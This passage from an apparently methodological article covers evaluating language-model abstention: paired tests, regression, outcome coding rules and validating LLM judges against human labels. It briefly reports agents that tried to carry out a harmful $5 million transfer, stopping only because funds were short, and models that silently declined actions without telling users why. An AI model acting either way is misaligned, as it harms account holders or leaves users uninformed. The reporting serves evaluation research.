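Since each pipeline gets the same questions, the researcher can compare them with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which two pipelines behaved differently. Suppose that out of 200 unanswerable questions, there are 30 on which the program pipeline abstains and the prose pipeline answers, and 14 on which the reverse happens. If there were no real difference between the pipelines, each of these 44 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

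Tong and colleagues used this test and corrected for multiple comparisons. They calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole problems. Resampling should keep all the results for a problem together, including those for both versions of the pair, because treating repeated attempts as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. A regression can estimate interactions and separate discrimination from readiness to abstain at the same time. Let P be the chance of abstaining, U be 1 for an unanswerable question and 0 otherwise, and B be 1 for format B and 0 for format A:

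z(P) = β₀ + β₁U + β₂B + β₃UB

With the invented rates for the two formats, β₁ is 1.53, which is format A's d′. β₂ is 0.64, so the model abstains more often in format B, even on answerable questions. β₃, the difference in d′ between the formats, is −0.05, so discrimination is almost unchanged.

The regression for the full experiment would have terms for notation, executor and escape value. Terms multiplied by U describe discrimination, and the others describe readiness to abstain. For example, the product of U, executor and escape value tests whether the escape value improves discrimination more when the executor is a solver. The regression should also let the baseline vary by question pair, much as Tong and colleagues' model of accuracy lets it vary by problem.

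Estimating an interaction precisely takes many questions. With 200 unpaired questions of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference in d′ between A and B would be about ±0.4. Pairing would usually narrow the interval, but without it, halving the width would take 800 questions of each kind. An interaction is a difference between two such differences, and its interval is about 1.4 times as wide.

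### What counts as an abstention

The outcome categories have to be the same for every format, and the researcher should fix them before seeing the results:

- A deliberate abstention is a final output that declines to answer because of the question or the model's own limits. A program that runs and prints "cannot be determined" qualifies. So does a prose explanation that breaks a JSON form, so someone should read malformed outputs before discarding them.

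- Construction failures include mistranslations as well as crashes and failed proofs. A solver's AMBIG verdict therefore belongs here if the formulas left out something that the question said. This means checking a sample of translations by hand.

- A timeout is an output cut short by a limit on tokens, time or attempts. If the researcher's own server fails, the run should be repeated and not counted.

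- An answer that rests on an invented assumption is a guess, even if the assumption is reasonable. The researcher should record whether the final response states it.

The remaining outputs are ordinary right and wrong answers. Here are invented results for 100 questions of each kind:

| | Unanswerable: prose | Unanswerable: program | Answerable: prose | Answerable: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
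| Deliberate abstention | 60 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Construction failure | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Timeout | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| **All three merged** | **62** | **70** | **12** | **40** |
| Definite answer | 38 | 30 | 88 | 60 |

Merging the first three rows and reporting only recall would make programs appear to abstain better, by 70% to 62%. Counting only deliberate abstentions reverses the result, at 40% to 60%. The programs crashed just as often on answerable questions, so a crash is not evidence that the model recognized a question as unanswerable.

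A third option is to leave both construction failures and timeouts out of the total, which gives the program pipeline a recall of 40 out of 70, or 57%. This figure measures how the pipeline performs when nothing breaks or times out, and is worth reporting alongside the 40%, which measures what a user gets. The 57% can overstate how well the pipeline works if its programs tend to fail on the hardest questions.

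Some programs crash because information is missing, such as when they use `maths_done` without giving it a value. Liu and colleagues describe a similar case with agents, which they call "accidental safety". Three models were asked to transfer $5 million from a personal account, and they tried to do it, stopping only because the account held $4,825.33. When a program crashes, a researcher could ask the model to fix the error and then see what the program prints. If it prints 11 for Paige's problem, the crash only delayed a guess.

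Coding rules can change the ranking of real models. *AgentAbstain* counts it as a failure when an agent holds back from a harmful action without telling the user why. Counting these cases as successes would raise Kimi K2.5's paired score from 33.5% to 57.6%, because that model often stopped silently. The rule for runs that hit a limit or returned nothing made less difference overall, but it determined whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7 came first.

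### Should the judge read the reasoning?

A program's output is easy to classify automatically, but a prose answer usually has to be judged by a language model. If that judge also reads the reasoning, it will find more doubt in prose than in code, because code has few places to express doubt. The model being tested would then appear to abstain more often in prose, even if its final answers were equally definite in both formats.

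Judging abstention from the reasoning also produces errors. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) compares an automatic abstention detector with three people on 100 responses. The detector counted 43 as abstentions, while the people, by majority vote, counted 33. Most of the detector's 13 false alarms were responses that expressed doubt at length but ended in a definite answer, or valid negative answers such as "Neither".

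Judges identify some features of reasoning less reliably than others. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a judge and a person both labelled 100 reasoning traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance and 1 for perfect), was 0.74 on whether the model endorsed a source's claim but only 0.46 on whether it questioned the claim. Gu and colleagues had better results with two narrower tasks. One judge decided whether a response identified missing information and another decided whether it abstained. Their decisions matched human labels about 96% of the time.

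It is probably best to decide whether a model abstained from its final response alone, and to report doubt in the reasoning separately. The judge also shouldn't know which format produced the response. A script could convert each pipeline's final output to the same plain wording before the judge sees it.

The judge also shouldn't be given the label that says whether the model should have abstained. The *AbstentionBench* judge's prompt, as reproduced in *AbstentionOPSD*, includes this label. The judge may lean towards it when a reply is borderline, which would raise H, lower F and inflate d′. Prose probably has more borderline replies than code, so its d′ would be inflated more. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge was given only the model's output.

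### Does a stated assumption count?

The response "Assuming that Paige finished all her science, she has 11 maths problems left" is hard to classify because it gives a number but also states the assumption behind it. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty, adds enough caveats, or answers each possible reading of an ambiguous question. Xie and colleagues also include making assumptions in the definition of abstention their judge uses. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition*, the people who checked the detector counted any concrete answer as an answer, even if the response expressed doubts first.

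Counting stated assumptions as abstentions favours prose, because a program's output can hide an assumption that a prose answer would state. This is partly fair, since the reader of the prose gets a warning, but the model has still chosen one possibility without support. It is better to put conditional answers in a separate category and report results both with and without counting them as abstentions.

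Simple word searches have the opposite problem and miss abstentions. Moon compared a language-model judge with a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. Without the "I abstain" instruction, the judge classified 12.7% of replies as abstentions declared in the first sentence and another 7.7% as abstentions that weren't. For most of the models, the rule would have missed nearly all abstentions because they weren't declared in the first sentence.

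### Checking the judge against people

Agreement among several automatic judges is reassuring but not enough, because they can all make the same mistake. *TRAPSBench* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement among three judges; the lowest κ was 0.84, for whether models had abstained on certain ill-posed questions. Evaluators still need to compare the judge's labels with human labels, ideally from several people who work independently and don't see the judge's verdicts.

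The sample used to check a judge against human labels has to cover every format. Moon's main judge agreed with human labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, but all of them came from prompts without the "I abstain" sentence. That figure can't show that the judge worked equally well on replies to prompts with the sentence.

Even a moderate difference in the judge's accuracy between formats can make abstention rates appear to differ when they don't. Suppose a model truly abstains 20% of the time in both prose and JSON, and the judge catches 91% of those abstentions. If the judge also mistakes 19% of the definite prose answers for abstentions, about the rate in the detector study, the measured rate for prose will be 33%. If it makes that mistake with only 2% of the definite JSON answers, the measured rate for JSON will be 20%.

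When the judge's error rates are known for each format, a researcher can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For prose this gives (33% − 19%) / (91% − 19%), or about 20%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If people label 100 definite answers in a format and the judge is right about 90 of them, its true accuracy could easily be 6 points higher or lower, so detecting a small difference between formats requires a much larger sample.
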